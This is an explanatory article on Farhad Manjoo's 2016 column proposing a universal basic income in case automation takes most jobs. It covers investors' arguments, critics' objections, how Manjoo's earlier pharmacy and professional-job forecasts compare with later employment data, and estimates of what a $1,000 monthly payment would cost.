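# Farhad Manjoo's 2016 column on universal basic income and automation

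## What the column proposed and whose idea it was

In early March 2016 The New York Times published Farhad Manjoo's column "A Plan in Case Robots Take the Jobs: Give Everyone a Paycheck". It was about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, with no income test or work requirement. Economists and campaigners had discussed such payments for decades, mostly as a remedy for poverty. Manjoo wrote about a newer argument, then popular among technology investors, that a country would need UBI if machines took over most paid work.

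Manjoo, who uses the pronoun "they", wrote for the online magazine Slate from 2008 to 2013, including a 2011 series on robots and jobs. After a few months at The Wall Street Journal, they became the Times's technology columnist in January 2014. When they wrote the 2016 column, their beat was the technology industry, not welfare policy. They moved to the opinion pages in 2018 and left the paper in 2023.

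A UBI pays a surgeon and an unemployed cook the same amount, and the cook keeps the payment after finding work. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Robots Take Our Jobs, Should Everyone Still Get a Paycheck?*, an explainer from the same spring, adds that recipients don't have to show that they are looking for a job and may spend the money as they like. Means-tested welfare goes only to people with incomes below a limit, and it usually shrinks as they earn more. A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment that people can spend as they like, but it usually goes to a chosen group, such as people on low incomes. MIT Technology Review's *Free money! What's not to like?*, a critical response to Manjoo, traces the idea to the negative income tax that the economist Milton Friedman proposed in the early 1960s, under which the tax office pays people whose earnings are low. Richard Nixon and George McGovern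 both backed some version in the 1972 presidential campaign.

### The argument

This account relies on what other writers quoted and reported from the column. The fullest excerpt is in No More Mister Nice Blog's *If You Think Our Tech Overlords Will Compensate Us for Eliminating All* (2016), a hostile post from 9 March.

Manjoo starts by supposing that "computers come for most of our jobs". In this scenario, robots replace manual laborers, and self-driving vehicles replace truck drivers, cabbies, delivery workers and pilots. Software reduces the number of doctors, lawyers, executives and technology columnists at The New York Times.

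The argument then treats automation as a gain. Machines that do most people's work also produce the goods, so the country as a whole is no poorer, but most people lose the wages that gave them their share. *A Plan in Case Robots Take the Jobs* (Keay, 2016) reproduced the summary line on the day the column came out. It says that some technologists see machine intelligence as "something like a windfall".

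Under the proposal, the government would send each adult about $1,000 a month, which Manjoo estimated would roughly cover basic needs for many Americans. People would be "free to become artists, scholars, and entrepreneurs", a phrase MIT Technology Review attributes to Manjoo.

Only the middle step is close to automatic. The displacement is a forecast, and the windfall goes first to whoever owns the machines. It reaches everyone else only if a government taxes it or takes a stake in it, which requires a political decision however productive the machines are.

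### How far Manjoo endorsed it

In most of the surviving text, Manjoo writes as a reporter describing other people's idea. He introduces the scenario and the payment with "Let's say" and "imagine". He calls the proposal "their plan", referring to "the very technologists who are now building the bot-ruled future". The summary line also attributes the windfall view to "some technologists".

Contemporaries read Manjoo as sympathetic to the idea. A week after the column, the Times ran an exchange between Manjoo and its economics columnist Eduardo Porter, and No More Mister Nice Blog described Porter as disagreeing with Manjoo "about this solution". The line about artists and scholars, as quoted, lacks the qualifier "supporters believe". The headline is an imperative, but a conditional one ("in case"). On this evidence, Manjoo found the idea attractive and treated it favorably. In the quoted passages,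 Manjoo does not call on Congress to enact it or claim that the jobs will disappear.

It is harder to establish whom the column drew on. In the excerpts, Manjoo credits "a cadre of venture capitalists in New York and Silicon Valley" but names nobody. Two likely sources are Albert Wenger, a partner at the New York firm Union Square Ventures, and Sam Altman, then president of the San Francisco start-up incubator Y Combinator. Both fit the description and had publicly argued for basic income before March 2016, but the independent accounts do not confirm that Manjoo quoted or interviewed either of them. They also do not confirm a role for Andy Stern, the former president of the Service Employees International Union, whose book on the subject, *Raising the Floor*, came out in June 2016, three months after the column.

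### Why investors took it up

Interest among investors had been building for two or three years. The P2P Foundation's *Why the Tech Elite Is Getting Behind Universal Basic Income* (2015), an article by the journalist Nathan Schneider, reported enthusiasm at hacker meet-ups, at the futurist Singularity University and among financiers. Replacing many programs with one check appealed to people who like simple systems. The economics blogger Steve Randy Waldman called basic income "VC for the people", meaning venture capital that lets anybody try out a project. Investors were also worried about their own products. Wenger, whose firm was funding apps that taught languages and hailed cars, told Schneider that machines were beginning to do much of what people had always done, and asked how society could avoid splitting into those with wealth and those without.

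Education Week (2016) similarly reported that the investors said they understood better than anyone how many jobs technology could destroy and wanted to offer a responsible answer. Not all of them expected mass job losses. Marc Andreessen, the Netscape co-founder turned investor, called basic income "a very interesting idea" but had written in 2014 that he did not believe robots would take all the jobs.

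Wenger's reply to that 2014 post, on his blog Continuations, is one of the clearest statements of the investors' case. He shared Andreessen's hope for a world in which people spend their time on art, science and exploration, but objected that such activities pay badly or not at all, and that nearly half of Americans had no savings to live on while they pursued them. A basic income, he argued, would free people to do them, leave markets intact, and let crowdfunding grow while government shrank. It might even lower prices by giving people time to volunteer. It would also "force us to more rapidly automate dangerous and unpleasant jobs", because the people who hold them would rather do something else. Manjoo's column presents the payment as a response to automation, whereas Wenger also saw it as a cause.

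Wenger developed the point in *World After Capital*, a book he drafted in public. Its chapter *Trapped* describes a "job loop" in which people sell their labor and spend their wages on things other people make, which pays those people's wages. A single company can do without workers, but an economy in which wages pay for most purchases cannot. Wenger illustrates this with a story in which a Ford manager asks Walter Reuther, the leader of the American auto workers' union, how he will collect union dues from robots, and Reuther asks how the manager will get them to buy Fords.

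Many economists answer that displaced workers find other work, and call the contrary belief the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistake of supposing that there is a fixed amount of work. Wenger calls their confidence the "magic employment fallacy" because, although new jobs have always turned up so far, nothing in economic theory guarantees that the wage at which everyone finds work is high enough to live on. His example is the horse. American farms and transport used 25 million horses in 1915 and 3 million by 1960, because machines had become better at everything horses did. He concedes that people have a much broader range of skills than horses, but his argument holds even if work doesn't vanish, as long as machines become cheap enough to pull some people's wages below the cost of food and rent.

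The other half of Wenger's case does not depend on a forecast. In an excerpt from *World After Capital* on economic freedom, he asks whether readers could still pay for food, shelter and clothing if they quit their jobs today. Anyone who could not is "not economically free", he says, and cannot freely choose an employer, a city or even whether to stay with a partner. He compares basic needs to air, which restricts nobody's choices because everybody can get it. If people had an income without a job, he argues, the need for housing and food would not restrict their choices either, and they could "embrace automation, not fight it". He presents this as the opposite of socialism, since recipients would buy what they need in markets instead of getting it from the state.

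Wenger's partner Fred Wilson introduced the posts to his readers in AVC's *The Basic Income Guarantee*. He wrote that he had not formed an opinion and was nervous about any system that encourages people not to work, but he thought the idea was worth discussing if low-skilled jobs really were going to disappear.

Altman's reasons were close to Wenger's. When he announced in January 2016 that Y Combinator would fund research on basic income, he wrote that he was "fairly confident" some version would be adopted nationally as technology eliminated jobs and created new wealth. Smithsonian Magazine also quotes his prediction that in fifty years it will seem ridiculous to have used "fear of not being able to eat" to motivate people to work. Stern came to the idea from the labor movement. In an October 2016 contribution to the Times, which Basic Income News summarized, he called for an immediate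 UBI as insurance against a difficult transition. This argument is more modest than one based on new wealth, because it makes sense even to someone who thinks mass displacement is unlikely, as long as the program is affordable.

### Porter's objection

Porter's main complaint was that the case "relies on an unlikely future". Afflictor's *Even George Jetson Takes His Briefcase To Work Every Day* quotes him telling Manjoo that if robots were taking the jobs, productivity (output per hour worked) would be growing fast, but it had slowed sharply. He could believe in a future with plenty of bad, poorly paid work, but not in one with almost no paid work. For the future he expected, he preferred wage subsidies, or insurance that tops up the pay of people who lose a good job and have to take a worse one. If there really was less work, people could share it by working shorter hours, as Norwegians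 and Germans already did.

The productivity figures bear on whether displacement was under way in 2016, while Manjoo's scenario was about what to do if it came. Porter's second point is more fundamental. Wenger also feared bad work at low pay, so he and Porter differ less about the future than about whether help should depend on having a job. A wage subsidy gives nothing to someone who looks after a parent or does unpaid research. It also keeps labor cheap for employers, which removes a reason to automate the worst jobs. Porter would answer that people lack good work, and that a payment "unrelated to work" does nothing to provide it.

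### The dispute over motives

Other critics focused on the investors. No More Mister Nice Blog asked why anyone should expect the tech industry to be generous after mass unemployment when it did so little about the harm it was already causing. It cited San Francisco, where the median one-bedroom apartment cost $3,500 a month and a soup kitchen faced eviction after a rent increase of nearly 60 percent. MIT Technology Review objected to "writing off a large number of people" as irrelevant to the economy, and wanted Silicon Valley to work on closing the income gap it had helped create. Such criticism has continued. Sadowski, in *Why Silicon Valley is Embracing Universal Basic Income*, reports the criticism that UBI lets companies automate jobs away without guilt, and Rushkoff (2018), in *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income*, calls the plan a tool for "our further enslavement".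 The Indypendent's *Bargaining With Robots* (2018) suggests that the tech elite talk about basic income easily because they know it is not coming soon.

The charge fits some investors better than others. Schneider interviewed Chris Hawkins, who had made his money from software that automates office work. Hawkins wanted to fund basic income by ending public housing, food assistance and Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Under that plan the poor would lose services so that everyone, including the rich, could receive a check. Wenger also wanted a much smaller government, but he wrote in 2014 that the money should come from taxes on companies and individuals "(like myself)" who had gained from technological change. His offer to pay makes it less likely that he was just looking for an alibi, though a blog post didn't commit him to paying anything.

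Supporters of basic income argue that it shifts power toward workers no matter who proposes it, which is a better answer than pointing to the investors' good character. A University of Bath blog post explains that workers with a basic income can credibly threaten to quit because they would have something to live on, so employers who expect people to leave have to offer better conditions. Proponents call this the "power to say no" to bad work. The Indypendent distrusts the tech elite but accepts this argument, and it expects that workers will have to fight for the policy against those who would keep the gains of automation for themselves.

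The mechanism works only if the payment is large enough. The Marxist feminist Kathi Weeks, who supports basic income, warned in Schneider's article that if the payment were too low, people could not afford to quit, and employers would cut wages and leave the public to make up the difference. Manjoo's $1,000 a month might let a worker in a cheap town quit a bad job, but it would have covered less than a third of the rent on that median San Francisco apartment.

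Some proponents no longer base their case on a jobless future. In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, a 2025 reply to a new article by Porter, Santens describes UBI as a floor on which people add their earnings and denies that it is a plan for a world without jobs. Santens, an advocate whose patrons include Wenger, expects AI to disrupt perhaps 10 to 25 percent of work. Others still make the older argument. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) cites a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the entire workforce within 30 years, who suggested that the resulting wealth could support laid-off workers through a universal basic income.

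## Manjoo's forecasts about machines and jobs, from 2011 onward

When the 2016 column appeared, Manjoo had been writing for almost five years about its premise, that computers would take most jobs. They first made the case at length in *Will Robots Steal Your Job?*, a week-long Slate series in September 2011 on pharmacists, doctors, writers, lawyers and scientists. Manjoo had family in two of these professions, as their father was a pharmacist and their wife a pathologist.

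### Why professionals were supposed to be next

Manjoo started from MIT labor economist David Autor's work on job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid work grows while jobs in the middle decline. Since the 1980s, the United States and several other industrial countries had been losing secretarial, administrative, repair and factory jobs. Autor blamed this partly on weaker unions and a declining federal minimum wage, but mostly on information technology.

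Autor says middle-skilled jobs consist largely of routine tasks, which follow steps a programmer can write down. A secretary files, sorts and checks calendars for conflicts. A tax preparer asks a series of questions and does calculations with the answers. Much of this work can also be done from anywhere, so employers can send the parts software can't do to countries with lower wages. Cleaning, gardening and child care are harder to automate or send abroad because somebody has to be there in person. Plenty of people will also do these jobs for low pay, so there is little reason to build machines to do them.

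That left professionals, whose high pay gives employers a motive to replace them. But on Autor's theory, professionals had been safe because their work was not routine. Manjoo therefore also had to argue either that professional work is more routine than its prestige suggests or that software was learning to do work that isn't routine. Manjoo made the first argument about pharmacy and the second about science.

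Autor himself was more cautious. A March 2011 New York Times article that TaxProf Blog (2011) excerpted says he thought automation had begun to slow job growth at the top as well. But Language Log's *Legal automation* quotes him as saying there is "no reason to think that technology creates unemployment", because in the long run people find other things to do, though he doubted that the new jobs would always be better.

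Most economists agreed with him, and their standard example was farming. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Machinery let fewer people grow more food, which made food cheaper. Households spent the savings on other things, and other people found work producing them. Manjoo put this objection to Martin Ford, a software developer who had self-published a book on automation, *The Lights in the Tunnel*, in 2009. Ford accepted that new industries would appear but doubted that they would need many workers. He said Google, Facebook, Netflix and Twitter had few employees for their size because new companies apply information technology to everything from the start.

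Ford's examples don't quite answer the objection. Tractor makers never hired all the displaced farmhands, but the money people saved on food paid for jobs in shops, schools and hospitals. Google can likewise stay small without causing unemployment, as long as people spend their money on something that still takes human labor. Ford's stronger point is that information technology spreads to old jobs as well as new ones, so in time there might be little work left that needs people.

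In *We can always get jobs working at the local robot factory*, the economist John Horton answered the series with the example of North Dakota, where new drilling methods had made it profitable to extract oil that companies used to leave in the ground. Thousands of people moved to the state, and unemployment fell close to zero. The example shows that technology can raise the demand for labor, though drilling rigs don't compete with people across as many tasks as software might. At Slate, Torie Bosch replied that a person may still have "a complementary role" in work that a robot can do, as quoted in The Week's *Will robots steal white-collar jobs next?*

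### The pharmacy test

Pharmacy was Manjoo's most detailed case and the easiest to check against official statistics. At a University of California, San Francisco hospital, Manjoo watched a room-sized robot pick up single pills with a suction arm, seal each in a barcoded bag and bind each patient's bags on a plastic ring. A nurse scanned the barcodes at the bedside. The machine had cost $7 million, less than a year's salary for the pharmacists, by Manjoo's estimate. According to Slate, it filled 350,000 prescriptions without a dispensing error, and the first fault was a printer problem that its operators quickly caught.

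Before the robot arrived, about half of the hospital's more than 100 pharmacists spent their time dispensing and checking drugs. The hospital laid none of them off, and nearly all of them moved to other work, such as preparing intravenous drugs and adjusting patients' medication, which the hospital had neglected while they were filling prescriptions.

Manjoo doubted that this could happen across the profession. About two-thirds of American pharmacists worked in retail, where there was less demand for medical advice, and those Manjoo asked said their daily routine took little medical judgment. A retail robot cost about $200,000, less than two years of a pharmacist's pay. One study had found an error in one of every 55 prescriptions at a traditional pharmacy, against one in 1,000 at an automated mail-order pharmacy. One pharmacist said most of the profession had jobs only because the law required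 a pharmacist to be present, and Manjoo expected regulators to relax such rules. Manjoo predicted that over "the next 10 to 15 years" robots and software would spread into many workplaces, and that pharmacists would be among the first highly skilled professionals to lose their jobs.

The fifteen years ended in September 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacists*, an entry in the US government's guide to occupations, gives figures for 2010, and a later edition gives them for 2024.

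| | 2010 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist jobs | 274,900 | 335,100 | +22% |
| Median pay, pharmacists | $111,570 | $137,480 | +23% |
| Median pay, health practitioners who diagnose or treat | $71,490 | $101,370 | +42% |
| Median pay, all occupations | $33,840 | $49,500 | +46% |

A separate government survey, which leaves out some self-employed owners, has figures for a year later. It found 272,320 pharmacists in May 2011 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*) and 322,000 in May 2025 (industry analysts at Drug Channels, 2026), a rise of 18 percent. Manjoo's forecast was wrong unless the profession collapsed in the sixteen months after the May 2025 survey.

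Consumer prices rose by more than 40 percent between 2010 and 2024, so the typical pharmacist's pay bought less in 2024 than in 2010, while other health practitioners' pay roughly kept up with prices. In the article on doctors, Manjoo had warned that machines that help each worker do more would push salaries down. The figures fit that warning, but they can't show that machines were responsible.

The number of retail pharmacists has also fallen. Drug Channels counts 162,000 in May 2025, the fewest since its series began in 2010 and 14.2 percent below the 2017 peak. Hospitals employed 102,000 pharmacists and were still hiring. The two remaining national drugstore chains have closed nearly 3,000 stores since 2018, which Drug Channels attributes to shrinking margins and weaker sales at the front of the store. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects limited demand for retail pharmacists because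 companies are merging and more people get their prescriptions online or by mail. Neither source mentions robots, but some mail-order pharmacies are highly automated, as Manjoo pointed out in 2011, so automation there may explain some of the decline.

Pharmacists also took on new duties. The later official description of their work, unlike the earlier one, includes giving vaccinations. It also predicts that they will increasingly manage medication as members of healthcare teams. Pharmacy technicians, who Manjoo thought would use computers to take over pharmacists' tasks, held 471,200 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacy Technicians*. Their median pay rose 61 percent, from $28,400 in 2010 to $45,750. Some of the pharmacists' work may well have moved to technicians, but not enough to shrink the pharmacist profession.

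Official forecasts were not especially accurate either. Manjoo reported a government projection that the number of pharmacists would grow 17 percent within a decade, which people familiar with the new machines did not believe. The next edition raised the projection to 25 percent, for a total of 344,600 jobs by 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for May 2020 found 315,470, a rise of 16 percent in nine years and close to the projection that Manjoo's sources had dismissed. By then the government was predicting no growth between 2018 and 2028, as Drug Channels (2019) reported. The government's projection for 2024 to 2034 is 5 percent growth.

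### Doctors, writers, lawyers and scientists

In medicine, Manjoo expected specialists to suffer more than family doctors, because specialists repeat a narrow range of tasks, while family doctors have to find out what is wrong by talking with patients. One machine scanned slides from cervical cancer tests and marked ten areas on each for a person to examine. According to Slate, doctors and technicians in one study found 79.2 percent of abnormal slides without the machine and 85.8 percent with it. An examiner who could check 80 to 90 slides a day by hand could check 170 with the machine. Manjoo concluded that there would be less work for everyone. That follows only if the number of slides stays about the same, but doctors can end up ordering more tests when the tests become cheaper and better.

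When Manjoo wrote about lawyers in Slate, software could already search a company's email for evidence, and a Silicon Valley law firm had cut the time it took to prepare a start-up's incorporation papers from 20–40 hours to a handful. Manjoo predicted that automation would lower both the price of legal work and the demand for lawyers. They also predicted that it would bring legal help to the many people who could not afford a lawyer, which would increase demand for legal services. Whether lawyers lose out depends on which effect is larger, and the article gives no estimate of either.

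Lawyers were struggling at the time, but Language Log attributed this mainly to the recession and secondarily to over-recruitment by law schools, with document-search software playing "at best a minor role". Balkinization's *A More Nuanced View of Legal Automation* (2014) called Manjoo's series a "classic report" but argued that the studies behind such predictions supported a more nuanced view.

To examine automation in writing, Manjoo asked a colleague to build a program that chose web links as the blogger Jason Kottke would. It collected pages from sites Kottke followed and ranked them by the topics he usually tagged. Some choices were charming, and others were too old or too political. Kottke told Slate that readers came for his comments on the links, which the program didn't try to write. A few weeks later, in the radio commentary *The robots are coming! The robots are coming!*, Manjoo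 described software that turned baseball statistics into stilted but serviceable game reports.

The science article was about Eureqa, a program two Cornell researchers had built to find equations in data. It generated random equations, kept those that fitted slightly better than the rest, recombined them and repeated this billions of times. It used the motion of a double pendulum to recover the equation that expresses the conservation of energy. It also used data on a bacterium to produce an equation that worked, although nobody could explain why. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Manjoo, "I do think we'll be put out of business."

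Manjoo ended the series by arguing that anyone who felt secure had to believe either that computers would stop improving, which Manjoo ruled out, or that people would keep finding new jobs, which Manjoo called "just a hope" for most. Farm machines replaced one kind of human skill, whereas computers were improving at many. Manjoo admitted in Slate that the series did not address how people would make money afterwards, a question to which the 2016 basic income column offered an answer.

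### The productivity objection

Porter objected in 2016 that productivity was growing too slowly for robots to be taking the jobs. His objection relies on the fact that a country's output equals the hours its people work multiplied by what they produce in an hour. To halve its working hours without producing less, a country has to double its productivity. That takes growth of about 3.5 percent a year over twenty years, or about 7 percent a year over ten.

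The economist Dean Baker has since quantified the objection in *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the “Which Way Is Up?” Problem*. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, projected productivity growth of just over 1.6 percent a year for the coming decade. From 1947 to 1973 it was just under 3 percent a year, and unemployment stayed low for most of that time. Baker reasons that people who expect AI to end most jobs must be expecting something like 5 or 6 percent. He also points out that newspapers that carry worried articles about mass unemployment carry equally worried ones about falling birth rates leaving too few workers.

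The postwar figures are the strongest evidence against the displacement argument. Productivity then grew almost twice as fast as the projected rate without putting people out of work, because output grew too. Mass displacement therefore requires rapid productivity growth, but such growth can occur without it. The 1.6 percent figure is weaker evidence because it is a forecast, and people who expect an AI boom think it is wrong.

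Automation can also do a good deal of harm while productivity grows slowly. If a bank replaces a clerk with software and the clerk takes a job in a café, productivity rises at the bank, but the economy has one more worker in a job with low output per hour, so average productivity may hardly change. The objection therefore counts against Manjoo's scenario of a future with almost no paid work, but much less against job polarization or the badly paid work that Porter himself expected.

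### The reversal of 2022 and what followed

In October 2022 Manjoo changed their mind, writing in the Times that the predictions had underestimated human workers and overestimated computers. A study that Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published in July prompted the change. Handel took occupations that people often describe as threatened by technology and compared the warnings with employment data from 1999 onward (Conversable Economist, 2022). He identified 11 occupations at risk, and many had grown, according to *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Chris Farrell told Marketplace (2022) that in Handel's view technology usually changes the mix of jobs and skills without causing widespread job loss.

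Overall employment figures supported the same conclusion. That September, Noahpinion's *American workers need lots and lots of robots* noted that the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was about as high as at the peaks of 1990, 2007 and 2019. But Handel's employment data stopped before the pandemic, so they did not capture any effect of programs that could hold a conversation or write an essay, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the month after Manjoo's column.

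In a June 2023 column, Manjoo again predicted upheaval, this time in programming, but more cheerfully. Picciano, in *Farhad Manjoo*, quotes the column's central claim that AI could turn programming from a "rarefied, highly compensated occupation" into a skill that people in many fields pick up for their own work. Manjoo thought this need not be terrible for programmers, since the world would still need advanced coders, but found it plausible that programming would become obsolete, as the entrepreneur Matt Welsh had predicted. DeepMind's AlphaCode, one of the leading systems at the time, performed about as well as a beginner with up to a year of training. In passages that theodp (2023) posted on the technology forum Slashdot, Manjoo says they worry less about their children's dislike of coding because coding might be antiquated by the time the children look for careers. Manjoo left the Times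 that year, before much stronger models appeared.

The 2022 view that people had overestimated computers did not last. AI systems in 2026 write fluent prose, draft contracts, build software from plain-English instructions and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The machines Manjoo described in 2011 were far more limited. Manjoo's timing was too early for several professions, but their rejection of the idea that progress would stop has held up well.

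The other half of the reversal, that Manjoo had underestimated human workers, has more support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will still grow, by 3 percent between 2024 and 2034. It projected 14 percent growth for 2010 to 2020, but that period began just after a deep recession. The newer projections date from August 2025 and the latest survey of pharmacists from May 2025, so neither can measure the effect of the strongest current systems.

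The pharmacists' experience may also be a poor guide to those systems. The San Francisco robot could pick and pack pills, and the pharmacists moved to work it couldn't do, such as reviewing a patient's drugs. A system that can also review the drugs and answer the patient's questions leaves them less work to move to, unless the law still requires a licensed person to take responsibility.

Automation could also first affect people who have not yet been hired. One reader of theodp's post asked how anyone would learn advanced coding skills once companies had eliminated junior programming jobs. Companies can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off, so total employment in an occupation can hold steady for some time after new entrants have stopped finding work.

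## What a payment to everyone would cost

Manjoo's $1,000 a month comes to $12,000 a year for each adult. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Estimates of the Voting Age Population for 2015* (2016), a notice from the month before the column, puts the number of adults at 247,773,709. The gross cost of paying every adult would be $2.97 trillion a year. According to the U.S. Treasury, Social Security cost $916 billion in fiscal 2016, less than a third as much.

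The table repeats the calculation for 2026, using the number of adults from the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026) and the budget totals from Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, previous July | 247.8 million | 269.8 million |
| Gross cost at $12,000 each | $2.97 trillion | $3.24 trillion |
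| Federal spending | $3.85 trillion | $7.40 trillion |
| Gross cost as share of spending | 77% | 44% |
| Federal revenue | $3.27 trillion | $5.40 trillion |
| Gross cost as share of revenue | 91% | 60% |

The payment would take up a smaller share of the budget now than in 2016, but $1,000 also buys less. The government's deficit rose from $587 billion in 2016 to $1.99 trillion in 2026.

The country has come closest to such a payment with the three rounds of pandemic checks in 2020 and 2021. They totaled $3,200 per adult and $2,500 per child and cost $859 billion, according to AEI's *Small Dollar Demonstration Projects Can't Hide Guaranteed Income Program Cost* (2024). The payment in Manjoo's column would give each adult almost four times as much every year.

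### What people pay back in tax

The gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would both receive the payment and pay taxes to fund it. Suppose the government pays everyone an amount b and taxes all income at a flat rate t. A person with income Y receives b and pays tY, so their net gain is b − tY. The gain is zero at the break-even income, b/t, which is $60,000 if b is $12,000 and t is 20 percent.

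For the tax to cover the payments, t has to equal b divided by average income. A 20 percent tax is therefore enough only if average income is at least $60,000, as in this country of four adults:

| Income | Payment | Tax at 20% | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $150,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |

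The gross cost is $48,000, but the net cost, the amount that moves from one person to another, is $18,000. The other $30,000 goes back to the people who paid it.

Funding Manjoo's proposal in the United States in 2016 with a 20 percent tax would have required taxing $14.9 trillion of income. That was about 81 percent of the previous year's GDP, which left little room for deductions or untaxed income. With 2025's population, the same tax would have to apply to $16.2 trillion, or 55 percent of 2024 GDP. People would pay it in addition to the taxes that fund other government spending.

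Milton Friedman used the same arithmetic to show that a basic income with a flat tax is equivalent to a negative income tax. In his example, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017), a grant of 1,000 with a 20 percent tax leaves everyone with the same net income as a negative income tax with an exemption of 5,000. The Harvard economist Greg Mankiw, quoted in Santens's *The Cost of Universal Basic Income Is the Net Transfer Amount*, concluded that the difference between a universal payment and a targeted one "is only a matter of framing" if everyone ends up with the same net amount.

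Brookings (2019) objects that paying everyone leaves far less for the people who need it most. That is true if the government has a fixed sum to hand out, but not if it raises taxes along with the payment and takes the money back from people who don't need it.

The philosopher and economist Karl Widerquist estimated in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017) that paying $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would have a net cost of $539 billion and a gross cost of $3.415 trillion. *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967-2024*, which he later co-wrote, revises the method by using data on individual households and corrects the first net estimate from 2.95 to 3.70 percent of GDP. For 2024, it estimates that paying $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child, enough to lift everyone to the official poverty line, would have a net cost of $783.7 billion, about a sixth of the gross cost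 of $4.86 trillion.

These figures are low largely because both estimates assume a 50 percent tax that stops at the break-even income. At that rate, break-even on Manjoo's $12,000 would be $24,000 instead of $60,000. In the four-adult country, the person earning $30,000 would get nothing instead of $6,000. Only the person with no income would gain, and the net cost would fall from $18,000 to $12,000. Widerquist and his co-author calculate that, with existing taxes included, a family of four close to break-even would lose nearly 70 cents of each extra dollar it earned. They call their plan an illustration, not a practical proposal, and leave open who would pay the $783.7 billion.

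The gross cost matters even when the net cost is low. Net cost measures how much money moves from some people to others, but the government still has to collect the full gross cost, and the tax rates it needs for that affect how much people gain from working.

### Paying for it by cutting other benefits

Some supporters, such as the software entrepreneur Chris Hawkins, want to pay for UBI by ending existing programs. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) puts the total cost of the main American transfer programs, including public health insurance, at about $2.3 trillion a year. Abolishing all of them would not pay for a UBI of $12,000 a year per adult, which the paper estimates would cost about $3 trillion. If the government kept Social Security, Medicaid and Medicare (the health program for older people), ending the others would cover only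 about a fifth of the cost.

Retired and disabled people would have been among the losers. The average Social Security pension was $1,368 a month when Hoynes and Rothstein wrote, so a typical pensioner who exchanged it for $1,000 would have lost $368 a month. Someone on the average disability insurance benefit of $1,063 would have lost $63. If the payment had replaced health coverage as well, the average older household would have lost more than a third of what it received from the government. Many low-income families with children would also have been worse off if a small UBI had replaced their benefits.

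The winners would be working-age adults without children or disabilities. Hoynes and Rothstein found that households of such adults received only about $500 a person each year in the transfers they counted, adjusted for household size, while households with older people received $12,600. Some of the working-age adults are very poor and get almost no help now, which is a good argument for paying them something. But many have middle incomes, so cutting pensions to send them checks would move money up the income scale.

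*The Falling Cost of Basic Income* proposes a "hold-harmless" rule, under which UBI would replace existing benefits only up to the amount of the UBI payment. A pensioner with a $1,368 benefit would keep $368 of it on top of a $1,000 UBI. This protects people who already receive benefits, but it saves less money and keeps much of the complicated system that UBI was supposed to simplify. McGahey, in *Robots, Universal Basic Income, and the Welfare State*, warns that supporters worried about robots could end up allied with libertarians who want UBI in order to shrink public spending. The hold-harmless rule would be a sensible condition for such an alliance.

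### Paying for it with new taxes or debt

Andy Stern also proposed $1,000 a month, according to Upworthy's *An ex-union rep wants to give everyone $1,000 a month*. Albert Wenger wanted companies and individuals who had gained from technological change to pay. Andrew Yang's plan, which he campaigned on in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries, has the most detailed public accounts. It offered every adult citizen $1,000 a month.

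In *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Pomerleau estimated that paying Yang's dividend to 236 million citizens would cost $2.8 trillion a year. Yang's main source of money, a 10 percent value-added tax (a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production), would raise $952 billion, and four other taxes would bring the total to about $1.3 trillion. Yang would also have made people choose between the dividend and certain welfare benefits, which would save $151 billion. The plan was still about $1.5 trillion short.

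Yang expected economic growth to bring in another $800 billion to $900 billion. Pomerleau's model instead predicted a 3 percent fall in output, because the new taxes would make work pay less. Even if Yang was right about growth, his plan would have been hundreds of billions of dollars short. Pomerleau could balance the accounts only by cutting the payment to $750 a month and raising the VAT to 22 percent.

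In *How to Fund Universal Basic Income by Taxing Consumption*, Santens estimates that a 10 percent VAT could raise $1.76 trillion, nearly twice Pomerleau's figure. The economy has grown since 2019, and Pomerleau assumed that 15 percent of the tax would go unpaid, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. Santens would divide the money among adults and children, giving each person a little over $450 a month. If only adults received the money, it would cover a little over half of Manjoo's payment.

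The government could also borrow. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported on a study estimating that a $12,000 payment funded by debt would make the economy 12.6 to 13.1 percent larger after eight years, adding about $2.5 trillion to GDP. The study assumed that people would work as much as before. Even if they did, and the government collected a fifth of the extra output in taxes, it would raise $500 billion a year toward a bill of about $3 trillion. In 2026, borrowing the full cost would have raised the deficit from $1.99 trillion to more than $5 trillion.

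### Whether abundance would pay for it

Y Combinator gave a different answer in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), a post Altman signed with two colleagues that May. He admitted that they did not yet know how to pay for a basic income, which "seems fiscally challenging today". But he argued that if technology replaced enough jobs to make one necessary, it should also produce an abundance of resources, and the cost of living "should fall dramatically".

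The first half of this argument has merit, because the tax rate needed to fund a fixed payment falls as average income rises. Widerquist and his co-author found that bringing everyone in the United States up to the poverty line would have had a net cost of 9.35 percent of GDP in 1967 but only 2.67 percent in 2024. But the poverty line rises with prices, not with average incomes. The cost of a payment that kept up with average incomes would not have fallen so much as a share of GDP.

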